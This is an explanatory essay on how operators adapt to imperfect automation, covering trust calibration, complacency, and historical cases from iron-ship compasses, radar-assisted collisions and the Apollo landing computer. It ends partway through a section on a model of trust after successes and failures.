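# How Operators Adapt to Imperfect Automation and Autonomy over Time

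## What operators adapt to and how the changes are described

Automation is the use of a machine to carry out a function that a person used to perform, such as steering a ship, determining its position or warning of a collision. Autonomy is automation that selects its own actions for a period while a person supervises. Very little automation works perfectly, and operators, the people or crews who use or supervise it and can intervene, gradually find out where it fails. They then change how often they check it, which procedures they follow and how much they trust it. Researchers in human factors, a field between psychology and engineering that deals with people and machines at work, study these changes, which can improve or reduce safety. A crew that has learned where a machine tends to fail is well prepared to catch the next failure there, but may for the same reason have stopped looking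 for failures elsewhere.

### An alert that is usually false

Suppose an air traffic controller works at a display that sounds an alert whenever its software predicts that two aircraft will pass too close. After some weeks she notices that the alert nearly always sounds when two aircraft descend towards parallel runways, and that those pairs are nearly always safe. She now finishes what she is doing before she looks at an alert for such a pair.

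The controller is invented, but alerts this unreliable exist. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe cite air traffic systems in which the chance that an alarm is false may be well over one half. This is partly because designers usually set the alert threshold low, assuming that a missed collision is worse than a false alarm, and partly because real conflicts are rare. In one of their experiments with student pilots, the alert caught 42 of 46 real conflicts and sounded falsely for 16 of 34 harmless passes. Most of the alerts were true because more than half of the passing aircraft were real conflicts. If only one pass in a hundred were a conflict, about 98 of every 100 alerts would be false at the same hit and false-alarm rates.

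Saying that the controller has lost trust in the alert blurs the difference between her beliefs, attitude, intentions and actions. Lee and See's research review, *Trust in automation*, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that the automation will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable to a bad one. Her beliefs about the machine influence this attitude, which influences what she intends to do, and she acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or distrust it but leave it running because she has too much else to do.

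Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, divides these actions further into compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting on an alert or recommendation when the automation gives one. Reliance is leaving the automation to act, or taking the absence of an alert to mean that all is well. (Lee and See use "reliance" for both.) False alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance, so either can fall without the other. The controller's compliance has fallen, at least for parallel runways, but her reliance may be as high as ever. She has some reason to keep relying on the system, since its low alert threshold means it misses few conflicts.

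Calibration is how closely trust matches what the automation can do in the current conditions. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the machine's capability and distrust when it falls short. Trust also varies in what they call specificity. A person can trust or distrust a whole system, or she can hold different expectations of its functions and modes and revise them as conditions change. If parallel approaches really are harmless, the controller who discounts only the alerts they trigger is better calibrated than a colleague who discounts all alerts. Experience alone doesn't guarantee good calibration. In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, students did a visual detection task with a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were but kept responding to worthless ones until the end of the experiment.

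### Three kinds of imperfection

How an operator can sensibly adapt depends on how the automation goes wrong. Some faults occur at random, as when a component breaks or a sensor gives a bad reading. The operator can learn roughly how often this happens but not when, so she can't know when to be more careful. She can check at a steady rate, or keep a second source of information that doesn't share the first one's faults.

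Other failures occur predictably in certain conditions. A lane-keeping camera works poorly when snow covers the road markings, and a receiver for GNSS (global navigation satellite systems, such as the American GPS) works poorly where tall buildings block the sky. Learning helps most with these failures, because an operator who knows the conditions can focus her attention on them. The risk is that she then attends less to other situations, which may include failures she has not yet encountered.

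The automation can also work as designed and still not do what the operator expects. For example, a ship's autopilot may have one mode that holds a compass heading and another that follows a planned track and corrects for the current. An officer who believes the track mode is active when the ship is in heading mode will see a steady heading and no fault light while the current carries the ship sideways. This is a mode error, and people in the field call the resulting unexpected behaviour an automation surprise. Repairs won't prevent it because nothing is broken, and the autopilot's excellent record doesn't rule it out because that record shows only that the autopilot does what its current mode prescribes.

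Lee and See's account of the basis of trust helps explain why operators handle some of these cases better than others. They distinguish performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). On the job, an operator mostly learns the automation's track record, which is performance information. This is enough to estimate a random fault rate reasonably well. But she needs some understanding of process to foresee a failure in conditions she has never met, or to notice that the wrong mode is active, and she needs to know the equipment's purpose to recognize that she has taken it outside its intended use.

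Whether a fault is predictable also depends on what operators know. For example, a fault that looks random to a new crew becomes predictable once someone notices that it always follows a restart. Much of what researchers call adaptation consists of noticing such patterns. Operators can err by seeing a pattern in a few coincidences or by attributing the first signs of slow deterioration to bad luck.

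### Misuse, disuse and the trouble with complacency

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways people use automation badly, and most later writers have kept their terms. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. They name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, often because whoever set the alarm threshold ignored how rare the real event was. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Abuse is the automation of functions by designers and managers without due regard for the effect on human performance, which leaves the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. This term matters because it places part of the cause with people other than the operator. An operator who ignores an alert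 that is false nine times in ten looks like a case of disuse, but someone else chose the threshold that produces the false alerts.

The same workforce can both underuse automated aids and rely on them too much. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, starts from the finding that operators often make both errors. General advice to "trust the automation less" would therefore make underuse worse.

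Complacency is a monitoring failure classed as misuse, and it is the hardest of these terms to define. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) point out that detecting complacency by whether an operator misses a fault is somewhat circular, because the outcome that complacency should explain has become part of its definition. A ship's officer who compares the GNSS position with the radar once an hour has a one-in-three chance of checking during a fault that starts at an arbitrary moment and lasts twenty minutes, so he will miss most such faults. Missing one doesn't show whether he is complacent, because that depends on whether hourly checks were frequent enough.

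Complacency therefore has to be judged against a standard: an operator is complacent when they check automation less often than its fault rate and the stakes warrant. Merritt and colleagues describe a line of work that compares an operator's monitoring with an optimal rate. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. In that model, the best checking strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. This counterintuitive result shows how much the optimal rate depends on the penalties the modeller assumes.

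The standard must also account for workload. Merritt and colleagues report earlier experiments in which the automation's reliability affected monitoring when operators had several tasks at once, but not when monitoring was their only task. Shifting attention from a machine that rarely fails to manual work that must be done may be quite rational, but it delays the discovery of a fault when one occurs.

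A trusting temperament also doesn't determine how closely someone monitors automation. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire of complacent attitudes detected 53.4% of automation failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. The result surprised the field and is weak evidence by itself, but it is a good reason not to infer what people check from what they say about machines.

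There is an argument for dropping the word "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation consultancy, quotes the researchers Moray and Inagaki, who wrote in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". This criticism seems right about how people often use the word after an accident. It is less persuasive where someone has worked out in advance how much checking the situation called for, because evidence could then refute the claim that the operator was complacent.

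### The discovery-compensation cycle

Misuse, disuse and complacency describe an operator at one moment. To describe change over years it helps to have a name for a sequence that recurs, the discovery-compensation cycle. It has four steps:

1. Use reveals a flaw. The controllers in the opening case notice that alerts on parallel approaches are nearly always false.
2. People adopt a compensation, meaning any change in procedure, equipment or habit that copes with a known flaw. The controllers look at those alerts last. If operators devise a compensation without formal approval, as here, it is a workaround.
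3. Practice settles around the compensation. Newcomers learn it as the normal way to work, and after a time few people remember the reason for it.
4. A new flaw appears, either because the compensation created it or because the compensation had kept it out of sight. Two aircraft on parallel approaches really do converge, and the controller reaches the alert late.

When adaptation causes harm, most of it comes from the third step, which is hard for the operators themselves to notice. Sometimes they come to accept an abnormal signal because nothing bad has yet followed, which sociologists call normalization of deviance. They can also lose skills, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued: automation leaves people the hardest interventions and takes away the practice they would need for them.

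The cycle is a way of ordering cases, not a law. Many compensations are sound and last for decades without trouble. These rarely lead to a report, while those that end in a collision lead to a long one, so anyone who reads mainly about accidents will overestimate how likely the fourth step is.

Compensation can happen at the level of the individual, the crew, the organisation, the manufacturer or the regulator. For example, an air traffic controller gets into the habit of checking a particular alert last, and her shift teaches the habit to newcomers. The organisation that runs the centre then writes an instruction, or asks the manufacturer for a filter that suppresses the alert in that part of the airspace. A regulator may approve the filter or require it everywhere. The higher the level, the more people the compensation protects and the longer it lasts. But a controller who checks the alert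 last still sees it, whereas after the manufacturer installs the filter, nobody in the room can see how often the alert would have sounded or notice if the pattern changes. The drawback of an unapproved habit is that the manufacturer may never learn that controllers have to work around its alert.

Lee and See use a similar scheme, placing trust in an individual, organisational and cultural context. They observe that people use reputation and gossip to form expectations of others they have never dealt with, and that trust in automation differs between groups with different histories. In one study they cite, pilots accustomed to automation trusted it and relied on it more than students did. They also say that very little research had looked at any of these influences on trust in automation.

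That gap comes partly from the kinds of evidence available and the time each covers. Laboratory experiments cover minutes or hours. They can isolate a cause, but events happen faster than in real work. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots spent about 14 minutes in each condition, with a new aircraft every ten seconds and a real conflict roughly every twenty, a rate no working controller would meet. Fieldwork covers weeks to years and can reveal workarounds that nobody wrote down. Drawing on field studies of computerised plants, the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff described operators' trust as moving from trial and error, through understanding, to something like faith. Usage records from vehicles and other equipment can run for months and show what people did second by second, though seldom why. Incident reports accumulate over years, but they come only from people who chose to write them and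 include no count of uneventful days. Accident investigations can reconstruct the last minutes closely and follow the paperwork back a long way, but they cover cases that drew attention because they ended badly. Tests of remedies such as training usually measure the result soon after the change, too early to find out what people will forget. Archives span decades and can show how a compensation passed from a habit into a regulation, but they omit most of what individuals thought at the time. Hardly any source follows the same crew through all four steps, so claims about the whole cycle mostly rest on combining records of different people using different machines.

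## Historical records of compasses, radar and the Apollo computer

The magnetic compass in nineteenth-century iron ships is an unusually well-documented case of the discovery-compensation cycle. A compass is an instrument rather than automation, because it indicates a direction and a person decides how to steer. But a helmsman out of sight of land can't tell from the compass alone that it is wrong. The usual remedy, a set of magnets near the needle, also corrected errors that navigators otherwise corrected by hand, using a table. These two features make the compass a useful precursor to radar and to the computer that guided the Apollo landings.

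### Deviation in iron ships

A ship's compass can be wrong for two reasons. Magnetic north isn't true north, and the angle between them, called variation, changes from place to place. The iron in the ship also pulls the needle away from magnetic north, an error called deviation. A navigator can read variation from a chart, but deviation differs between ships, between spots on the same deck and between headings.

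Sailors dealt with compass errors caused by iron on board long before ships had iron hulls. According to Dead Reckonings' *Magnetic Deviation* (2009), João de Castro of Portugal blamed nearby guns and anchors for compass errors in 1538. A writer in the magazine *Household Words* (reproduced by Dickens Journals Online) attributed the 1842 wreck of the merchant ship Reliance, which killed 109 people, to a 46-foot iron tank on board whose effect on the compass nobody had considered.

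Iron hulls made deviation far worse. Shipbuilders hammered hard iron for months while the hull lay in one direction in the Earth's magnetic field, which turned the whole ship into a permanent magnet. Softer iron keeps little magnetism of its own, but the Earth's field magnetizes it temporarily, by an amount that depends on the ship's position and heading.

In July 1838 the Admiralty had George Biddell Airy, the Astronomer Royal, examine the iron steamship Rainbow in a dock basin at Deptford. His team turned the ship to a series of headings and at each compared the compass with the known bearing of a chimney across the river. Airy reported in *Account of Experiments on Iron-Built Ships* (1839) that the error reached 55 degrees near the normal steering position. On northerly headings, the compass showed a turn of nearly 97 degrees when the ship had turned 23.

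Airy worked out that almost all of this came from the ship's permanent magnetism, which at that spot was 82% as strong as the Earth's horizontal pull. He cancelled it with a bar magnet below the compass, pointing the opposite way, and added a roll of iron plate to correct the small remainder. His first setting overcorrected, so he moved the magnet farther away. He then measured errors that were all under two degrees, and thought the true error was no more than half a degree.

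He found a way to correct a cabin compass on the Ironsides, an iron sailing ship at Liverpool, without calculation. With the ship pointing north, the adjuster slides a magnet lying across the ship until the compass reads correctly. With the ship pointing east, he does the same with a second magnet lying lengthwise. The second step doesn't undo the first, because neither magnet affects the reading at the heading used to set the other. An earlier device, a single iron plate near the compass, had worked only in high magnetic latitudes. As the historian of science Whewell explained, the plate and the ship's iron changed their relative magnetic positions whenever the ship turned.

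### Scoresby's objection

Merchant shipping widely adopted Airy's magnets. William Scoresby, a clergyman and scientist who had commanded whaling ships in the Arctic, called the method "not only erroneous in principle but dangerous in practice", according to People's Collection Wales' *ROYAL CHARTER Science Ship*. He argued that hammering in the shipyard had magnetised the hull, so waves pounding on the plates could change its magnetism at any time. Magnets set in Liverpool would then be correcting for magnetism the hull no longer had.

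Airy's figures for the Rainbow imply that if the hull had lost a quarter of its permanent magnetism after he fixed the magnet in place, the compass would have been wrong by up to 12 degrees. The magnet would still have pulled at full strength, and everyone on board would have believed the compass was correct.

How far such an error puts a ship off course depends on its heading. The mathematician Archibald Smith derived a formula for this, which Frederick Evans, in *Reduction and Discussion of the Deviations of the Compass* (1860), applied to the iron ships of the Royal Navy:

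deviation = A + B sin z + C cos z + D sin 2z + E cos 2z

Here z is the heading by the ship's own compass, measured clockwise from north, and a positive deviation means the needle points east of magnetic north. The formula is approximate and works while the deviation stays below about 20 degrees. To find the five coefficients, the crew "swings" the ship, turning it through the points of the compass and recording the deviation at each. Eight headings are enough for a rough result.

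| Coefficient | Main cause | Estimate from eight headings |
|---|---|---|
| A | Misaligned compass, or soft iron placed unevenly | Average of all eight deviations |
| B | Permanent magnetism along the ship, and vertical soft iron ahead or astern | Half of (east − west) |
| C | The same, but across the ship | Half of (north − south) |
| D | Horizontal soft iron placed symmetrically | A quarter of (north-east + south-west − south-east − north-west) |
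| E | Horizontal soft iron placed unevenly | A quarter of (north + south − east − west) |

If B is 12 degrees and the rest are zero, the compass is right on a northerly heading, where sin z is 0. The deviation is about 8.5 degrees on north-east and 12 degrees on east, where sin z is 1. A ship that steers east by this compass is heading 12 degrees south of east, and after 60 nautical miles it is about 12.5 miles (60 × sin 12°) off its track. A captain who checked the compass while sailing north would find no error.

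Airy and Scoresby were closer on the physics than their public quarrel suggests. Airy had written in 1839 that nobody could be certain a ship's magnetism would stay the same over many years. He wanted a competent person to examine every iron ship, keep a magnetic register of it and repeat the examination at different times and in different latitudes. He thought a large change might be a warning that the iron had weakened. Ship owners could buy the magnets without arranging these examinations, and the magnets made a compass seem to need no further attention.

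### The loss of the Tayleur

The Tayleur was an iron sailing ship carrying emigrants to Australia on its first voyage. According to the Australian National Maritime Museum's *The wreck of the TAYLEUR*, it had no sea trials before it left Liverpool on 19 January 1854 with 581 passengers and 71 crew. It sailed west instead of south and hit the Irish coast.

Old Mersey Times' *Snippets after the Loss of the TAYLEUR 1854* reprints the findings of Captain Walker, who investigated for the Board of Trade. Before the pilot left the ship, the master, Captain Noble, noticed that two compasses differed by half a point (about 5.6 degrees). By Saturday morning the compass in front of the helmsman and another near the poop differed by as much as two points (22.5 degrees), and a third, between them, was too sluggish to use. Noble attributed the difference to some chain rigging and assumed that the helmsman's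 compass was correct. He also took no soundings, although he looked every hour at a chart that gave the depths, and he told Walker, "I think I did wrong."

Walker found that the owners had arranged for someone to swing the ship two months before it sailed, when the cargo was not yet on board. Noble had no azimuth compass, which he would have needed to measure the compass error at sea, though the owners had let him buy whatever he wanted.

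Scoresby took the wreck as proof of his argument. In a paper to the British Association that year, he claimed that the Tayleur's compass had an original deviation of 60 degrees, which magnets corrected, and that a storm had then shaken new magnetism into the hull. He may be right, since the ship was new and Dead Reckonings notes that some ships lost more than half of their original permanent magnetism in their first year. But Walker's evidence also fits other explanations. The compasses already disagreed while the pilot was on board, perhaps because of the cargo or a poor adjustment. The disagreement could also have grown from half a point to two points without a storm, because each compass on a ship has its own coefficients and the gap between two of them can widen when the ship changes course. Nobody measured the deviation during the voyage, so the wreck can't settle the dispute.

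The wreck does show habits that had formed around a correction to the compasses. The owners treated adjustment as a one-time task. When the compasses disagreed, Noble picked one and calculated from it. Soundings would have given him information that did not depend on magnetism.

### Magnets, cards and who should be responsible

Instead of correcting the compass with magnets, a crew could leave it alone and allow for its errors. After swinging the ship, they wrote the deviation for each heading on a card, and the navigator used the card to adjust his readings. The Royal Navy mostly worked this way. From 1843 its Compass Department required periodic examinations, and each ship had a standard compass on the centre line, raised and as far from iron as possible. Merchant ships usually steered by the compass they had corrected. According to an 1865 article in Masonic Periodicals, that compass was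 positioned to suit the helmsman and was exposed to great disturbance, and changes in the ship's magnetism continually upset the correction.

Cards had problems too. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated that a navigator had a fifty-fifty chance of applying a correction with the wrong sign. No card could help with a compass like the Rainbow's, because on some headings the ship's pull nearly cancelled the Earth's and left little force to hold the needle in any direction. Cards also go out of date for the reason Scoresby gave. If the Rainbow had sailed without magnets and lost a quarter of its magnetism, its old card would have been wrong by as much as 17 degrees, compared with 12 degrees with magnets. Scoresby's argument therefore supports checking any correction again at sea more than it supports avoiding magnets.

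Later measurements partly supported each man. Scientific American's *Adjustment of Compasses in Iron Vessels* printed a letter in which John Gray of Liverpool wrote that the steamship Sarah Sands had kept its adjustment as far south as the Straits of Magellan. Gray described only one ship, and he had patented a compass stand with adjustable correcting magnets. Evans's evidence is much better, because he analysed 42 iron ships. He found that the hull's magnetism was "highly permanent" in most of them, as Airy had hoped. By then Airy had changed his view slightly. His *Discussion of the Observed Deviations of the Compass in Several Ships* (1856) calls the hull's magnetism "subpermanent", because it changes slowly but probably more than a steel bar's does.

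The same records show unexpected changes that a single adjustment or a single card would have missed. In England the magnetism of HMS Vulcan's funnel and engines partly cancelled that of its hull. After months in far southern waters, the funnel and engines had reversed polarity, following the Earth's field, and their magnetism added to the hull's. The ship's largest deviation was about 11 degrees at Portsmouth in July 1852 and about 20 at Simon's Bay, near the Cape of Good Hope, the next February. Based on the hull alone, Evans would have expected it to fall by about a sixth. HMS Plumper, a wooden steamship, had smaller deviations than theory predicted when it reached Vancouver Island. Sixteen months later, without having left the area, it had larger deviations than it had started with in England, so a card that was accurate on arrival was now wrong.

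Much of the argument was about who should compensate for compass errors. *Compasses and sinking ships* (Croucher and Croucher, 2018) describes a nautical world divided between "applied" and "theoretical" approaches. Airy wanted central control, and in a letter to Michael Faraday of 4 March 1839 he proposed putting one person in charge of the magnetism of the whole iron navy. After the loss of the Tayleur, official bodies disagreed about who was at fault. The coroner's inquest, according to the University of Liverpool, cleared Noble and blamed the owners for letting the ship sail without properly adjusted compasses, while the Board of Trade faulted him for not taking soundings. Walker wanted the state to require every emigrant ship to carry an azimuth compass, and every iron ship to have its compasses adjusted and produce a card of errors before it sailed. Airy had asked for regular examinations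 fifteen years earlier.

### Radar and the Andrea Doria

Before ships had radar, officers who could not see through fog slowed down, sounded the whistle and listened. Merchant ships began to carry radar after the Second World War. Officers could then detect another ship many miles away in fog, and many of them slowed down less than the collision rules called for. They were adapting to equipment that worked well, and on most days the faster speed got passengers to port on time.

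On the night of 25 July 1956, the Italian liner Andrea Doria was approaching Nantucket in fog at close to full speed, and the Swedish-American liner Stockholm was coming the other way. Officers on each ship saw the other on radar well before the collision. The Andrea Doria's officers believed the ships would pass starboard to starboard and turned slightly left to make more room, while the officer in charge of the Stockholm believed they would pass port to port and turned right. The Stockholm's bow cut deep into the Andrea Doria's side. About fifty people died, and the Italian ship sank the next morning.

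Mariners came to call such accidents radar-assisted collisions. Without radar, both ships would probably have gone more slowly, and neither crew would have manoeuvred to avoid a ship they couldn't see or hear. The radar was not necessarily faulty. Its echoes were accurate, but people drew different conclusions from them about where the other ship was going.

The geometry makes such mistakes easy. Suppose two ships are on exactly opposite courses and will pass half a mile apart. At a distance of ten miles, each will see the other only about three degrees off the bow. On a radar picture aligned with the ship's own heading, if the ship swings three degrees while the officer reads the bearing, the other ship can seem dead ahead, and a slightly larger swing can put it on the wrong side. The picture also shows relative motion, so an echo's track across the screen combines the movements of both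 ships rather than showing the other ship's course.

Plotting deals with both problems. The officer marks the echo's position at timed intervals and draws a line through the marks. Extending the line shows how close the other ship will come, and subtracting his own ship's movement gives its course and speed. Several marks average out the swings in heading, and a bend in the line shows that the other ship has turned. On the Stockholm and the Andrea Doria, only the Stockholm's officer plotted, and the ships still collided. John Carrothers, a marine engineer who reconstructed the accident, proposed that this officer had misread the range scale and thought the other ship was much further away than it was. If so, it was a mode error, and careful plotting would have made a wrong distance look more trustworthy. The owners settled out of court, and no tribunal tested his theory or decided who was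 to blame.

Regulators responded by requiring every ship at sea to follow practices that individual crews had used to compensate for radar's limits. An international conference in 1960 added recommendations on radar to the collision regulations, and the 1972 regulations made the main points binding. Officers must use radar properly if they have it, which includes plotting or equivalent systematic observation, and they must not make assumptions from scanty information, "especially scanty radar information".

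Manufacturers later automated radar plotting. Radar sets with built-in computers now track echoes and display each ship's predicted path, which saves work in heavy traffic and removes drawing errors. But the prediction takes time to settle after the officer's own ship or the tracked ship turns, and until then the display can look as definite as usual. An officer who plotted by hand knew whether he had two marks or six, but one using an automatic plot has to remember that a neat line on the screen may be based on little data.

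### Apollo 11 and Apollo 14

The lunar module's guidance computer had little memory and ran many jobs in order of priority. If it became overloaded, it restarted, kept the essential jobs and dropped the others. During the Apollo 11 descent on 20 July 1969, the computer displayed program alarms that the astronauts, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin, didn't recognise. Engineers later traced them to the rendezvous radar, which the crew had left on in case they needed to abort and return to the command module. Because of its switch setting and a mismatch between two electrical supplies, the radar sent the computer a stream of meaningless signals, and counting these used up processing time.

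The controllers in Houston were able to tell the crew quickly to continue because they had prepared for such alarms after a mistake in a rehearsal a few weeks before. The instructors had triggered a similar alarm, and the controllers had called off a landing that could have gone ahead. Gene Kranz, the flight director, then had his team write down every program alarm and the right response to it. So the first three steps of the discovery-compensation cycle took place within a month, and when an unforeseen fault produced real alarms, the compensation worked. From the list, the controllers knew that the landing could continue if the alarms weren't constant and guidance was still working, but not why the computer was overloaded.

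The flaw on Apollo 14, in February 1971, was in the abort switch. A few hours before landing, controllers saw from the data that the computer was receiving an abort signal although nobody had pressed it. The signal went away when the crew tapped the panel, which suggested a loose piece of metal inside. The signal was harmless before the descent, but once the descent engine was running, it would have made the computer abandon the landing and fly back to orbit.

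Don Eyles, a young programmer at the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory, which had designed the guidance system, found a way round the switch. His workaround had several steps:

1. Before ignition, the crew entered a number that made the computer's own record show an abort program as already running. The computer then ignored the button.
2. The false record also interfered with the normal start of the descent, so Alan Shepard, the commander, advanced the throttle by hand after ignition.
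3. Edgar Mitchell, the lunar module pilot, keyed in commands that turned off the check for an abort signal and switched guidance back on.
4. He then restored the correct program number, and the landing went on under computer control.

The workaround also disabled the abort button. In an emergency, the crew would have had to type in the abort program when they had little attention to spare. Everyone concerned knew this, because the people who accepted the new risk had devised the workaround that day. The workaround was also too short-lived to become a habit whose reason people forgot. By contrast, the owners and crew of a merchant ship lacked this knowledge about magnets that an adjuster had installed months earlier.

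David Mindell, a historian and engineer, uses both episodes in *Digital Apollo* (2008) to examine how astronauts and engineers divided control. The astronauts were mostly test pilots and wanted to fly the landing, while many engineers expected the computer to do most of it. All six commanders who landed on the Moon took over from the automatic system near the surface, but they still flew through the computer, which turned their hand-controller movements into commands to the engine and thrusters. Mindell also describes two accounts people gave of the Apollo 11 alarms. In one, the computer failed and a skilled pilot saved the landing, which suggests giving pilots more control. In the other, the software coped with a fault that people had introduced through the design and the checklist, which suggests improving software and procedures.

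### What the records leave out

The compass dispute ran for more than twenty years, the rules on radar plotting became binding only in the 1970s, and the history of terrain warnings in aircraft is similarly long. Records covering such long periods can show people disagreeing about responsibility before anyone knew the outcome. Airy called for repeated examinations in 1839, before the Tayleur was wrecked, so he was not writing with hindsight.

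Like accident reports, most of these records begin when something goes wrong. No archive counts the ships that passed safely in fog because of radar, so we can't tell from the phrase "radar-assisted collision" whether radar caused more collisions than it prevented. The Royal Navy's compass records are a rare exception. Evans could say what was normal for an iron hull because he drew on nearly 250 tables of deviations, most of them from ships on which nothing dramatic happened. Scoresby could not, because he was arguing from one ship, the Tayleur. The Apollo records are a different kind of exception. They include recordings of almost every word and a great deal of computer data, but they cover only six landings.

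Historical records contain even less evidence of ordinary skill. Walker's report quotes a Lieutenant Prior, who had commanded a mail packet between Liverpool and Dublin for three years and had made the crossing by soundings alone. Soundings would have warned Noble of the coast whatever his compasses read. Other captains on that route may have worked the same way for years, and we know about Prior only because the Tayleur was lost and Walker needed a witness.

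## Theories of how trust, checking and procedures change

The records of the Tayleur don't show why Lieutenant Prior navigated by soundings while Captain Noble took none. Psychologists and engineers have mostly looked for the causes of such differences in the individual operator's skill, trust and attention. Sociologists and safety researchers have asked how a whole organisation's practice can change without anybody deciding to change it.

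### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify. They leave the operator the tasks they couldn't automate, and also expect her to watch the machine and take over if it fails.
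2. To take over, she needs manual skill, knowledge of how the process behaves and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing.
3. Skill and knowledge fade without use, and the picture takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.
4. She usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, so at that moment she needs more skill than usual.
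5. Nobody can watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. An operator who hasn't controlled the plant manually for months may also overshoot, and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections.

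Besides being boring, monitoring is difficult because a computer may decide faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules. She can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, even if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. Automatic control can also hide a failure. If a tank leaks slowly, the controller will keep the level steady by opening the supply valve further, until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge thought the usual remedies were weak. Alarms can detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Managers can make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

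Bainbridge also noted that if shutting a process down is simple and cheap, a machine can do it and nobody has to take over. Her argument is therefore strongest for processes that must keep running, such as an aircraft in flight. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. The theory would be in doubt if people who had never run a plant manually, and had no extra training, handled failures as well as those who had.

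Bainbridge knew of one plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. To her, this raised the question of how much skill matters to people. The workaround also gave the operators practice, whether or not they intended it.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend Bainbridge's argument to training, procedures and design. They distinguish how designers and managers assume people do a job (work-as-imagined) from how people actually do it (work-as-done). Nobody can foresee every condition, so operators vary what they do, as anaesthetic teams did when they reconfigured a new monitor before each operation. Hollnagel and Dekker think attempts to remove this variability increase the need for it. They also criticise the assumption, which Bainbridge didn't discuss explicitly, that a machine can take over one task without changing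 the rest of the work.

This usefully corrects the habit of treating every departure from procedure as an error, but it goes further than their evidence. They cite work suggesting that breaking a rule can be safer than following it, especially in unusual situations, but they don't estimate how often breaking one is more dangerous. Their claim about constraints could also be false for a particular procedure. An airline could test this by counting departures from a checklist before and after tightening it. If departures fell and no new problems appeared, the constraint would have worked.

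### Calibration and self-confidence

An operator's skill affects what she can do when the automation fails, while her trust in it partly determines whether she leaves it running. In 1987 Bonnie Muir proposed that trust in a machine develops in stages, much as trust between people in close relationships seems to. The operator first finds the machine predictable, then comes to regard it as dependable, and finally has faith that it will work in situations she hasn't seen. Muir also wrote about calibrating trust, which later became central to Lee and See's theory.

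Muir's later work with Neville Moray found nearly the opposite order. Participants had read a description of the automation's purpose, and for them faith mattered early and predictability came last. Lee and See reconcile the findings by dropping fixed stages. They argue that trust rests on whatever information the operator has, and that a new user often knows what a machine is for before seeing it work. Their account would be weaker if people who knew only a machine's track record, and nothing about its purpose, still began with faith. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) come close to saying this happens in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, where they write that people commonly assume a machine is perfect when they have no data on its capabilities, and lose this blind faith after the first error.

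Lee and See also separate calibration from resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a receiver's position errors become ten times as frequent near tall buildings. An officer who trusts it only slightly less there has poor resolution, even if her average trust is about right. Her trust can also lag behind changes in the receiver, so that for a while she still relies on it after it has deteriorated or avoids it after it has been repaired.

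An operator's trust also affects what she observes. An operator who distrusts an automatic pump controller runs the pump by hand and never sees the controller succeed. Another who trusts it slightly more leaves it on, watches it work and comes to trust it even more. Lee and See suggest that small differences in initial trust can therefore push one person towards fully manual control and another towards fully automatic control. High trust can also sustain itself because the operator checks less often and misses some of the faults that would have lowered it. The effect should be weaker for equipment that people can observe without relying on it, such as a display that marks possible targets on a picture they can also search themselves.

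In 1994, John Lee and Moray added self-confidence to trust, claiming that operators use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task by hand. Two people who trust a navigation aid equally may therefore use it differently because one of them knows the city. The claim also connects trust with Bainbridge's argument, because an operator who loses practice may become less confident, rely on the machine more and practise even less. If her confidence stays high while her skill declines, she may instead take over when the machine would have done better.

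Self-confidence can be badly calibrated. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people were more confident in themselves than in automation that performed just as well. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, would classify this as an appraisal error, a wrong estimate of what one of the options is worth. In their scheme, operators can also fail to recognise that they have a choice, or knowingly pick the option with the worse expected outcome. The last possibility is a problem for Lee and Moray's theory, because an operator might trust the machine more than herself and still turn it off. The night shift in Bainbridge's plant may have done this, if they valued running the process themselves.

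### A model of trust after successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned some of these ideas into a formula. In their model, predicted trust is a number between 0 and 1:

trust = a / (a + b)

Trust can be modelled as a/(a + b), where each success the operator observes adds a fixed weight to a and each failure adds another fixed weight to b. Suppose a starts at 2 and b at 1, a success adds 1 to a, and a failure adds 3 to b. These weights are illustrative, and researchers would have to estimate them for a real person. Trust starts at 2/3, or 0.667, and rises to 22/23, or 0.957, after twenty successes. One failure then raises b to 4 and cuts trust to 22/26, or 0.846. Trust returns to 0.957 only when a reaches 88, after 66 more successes.

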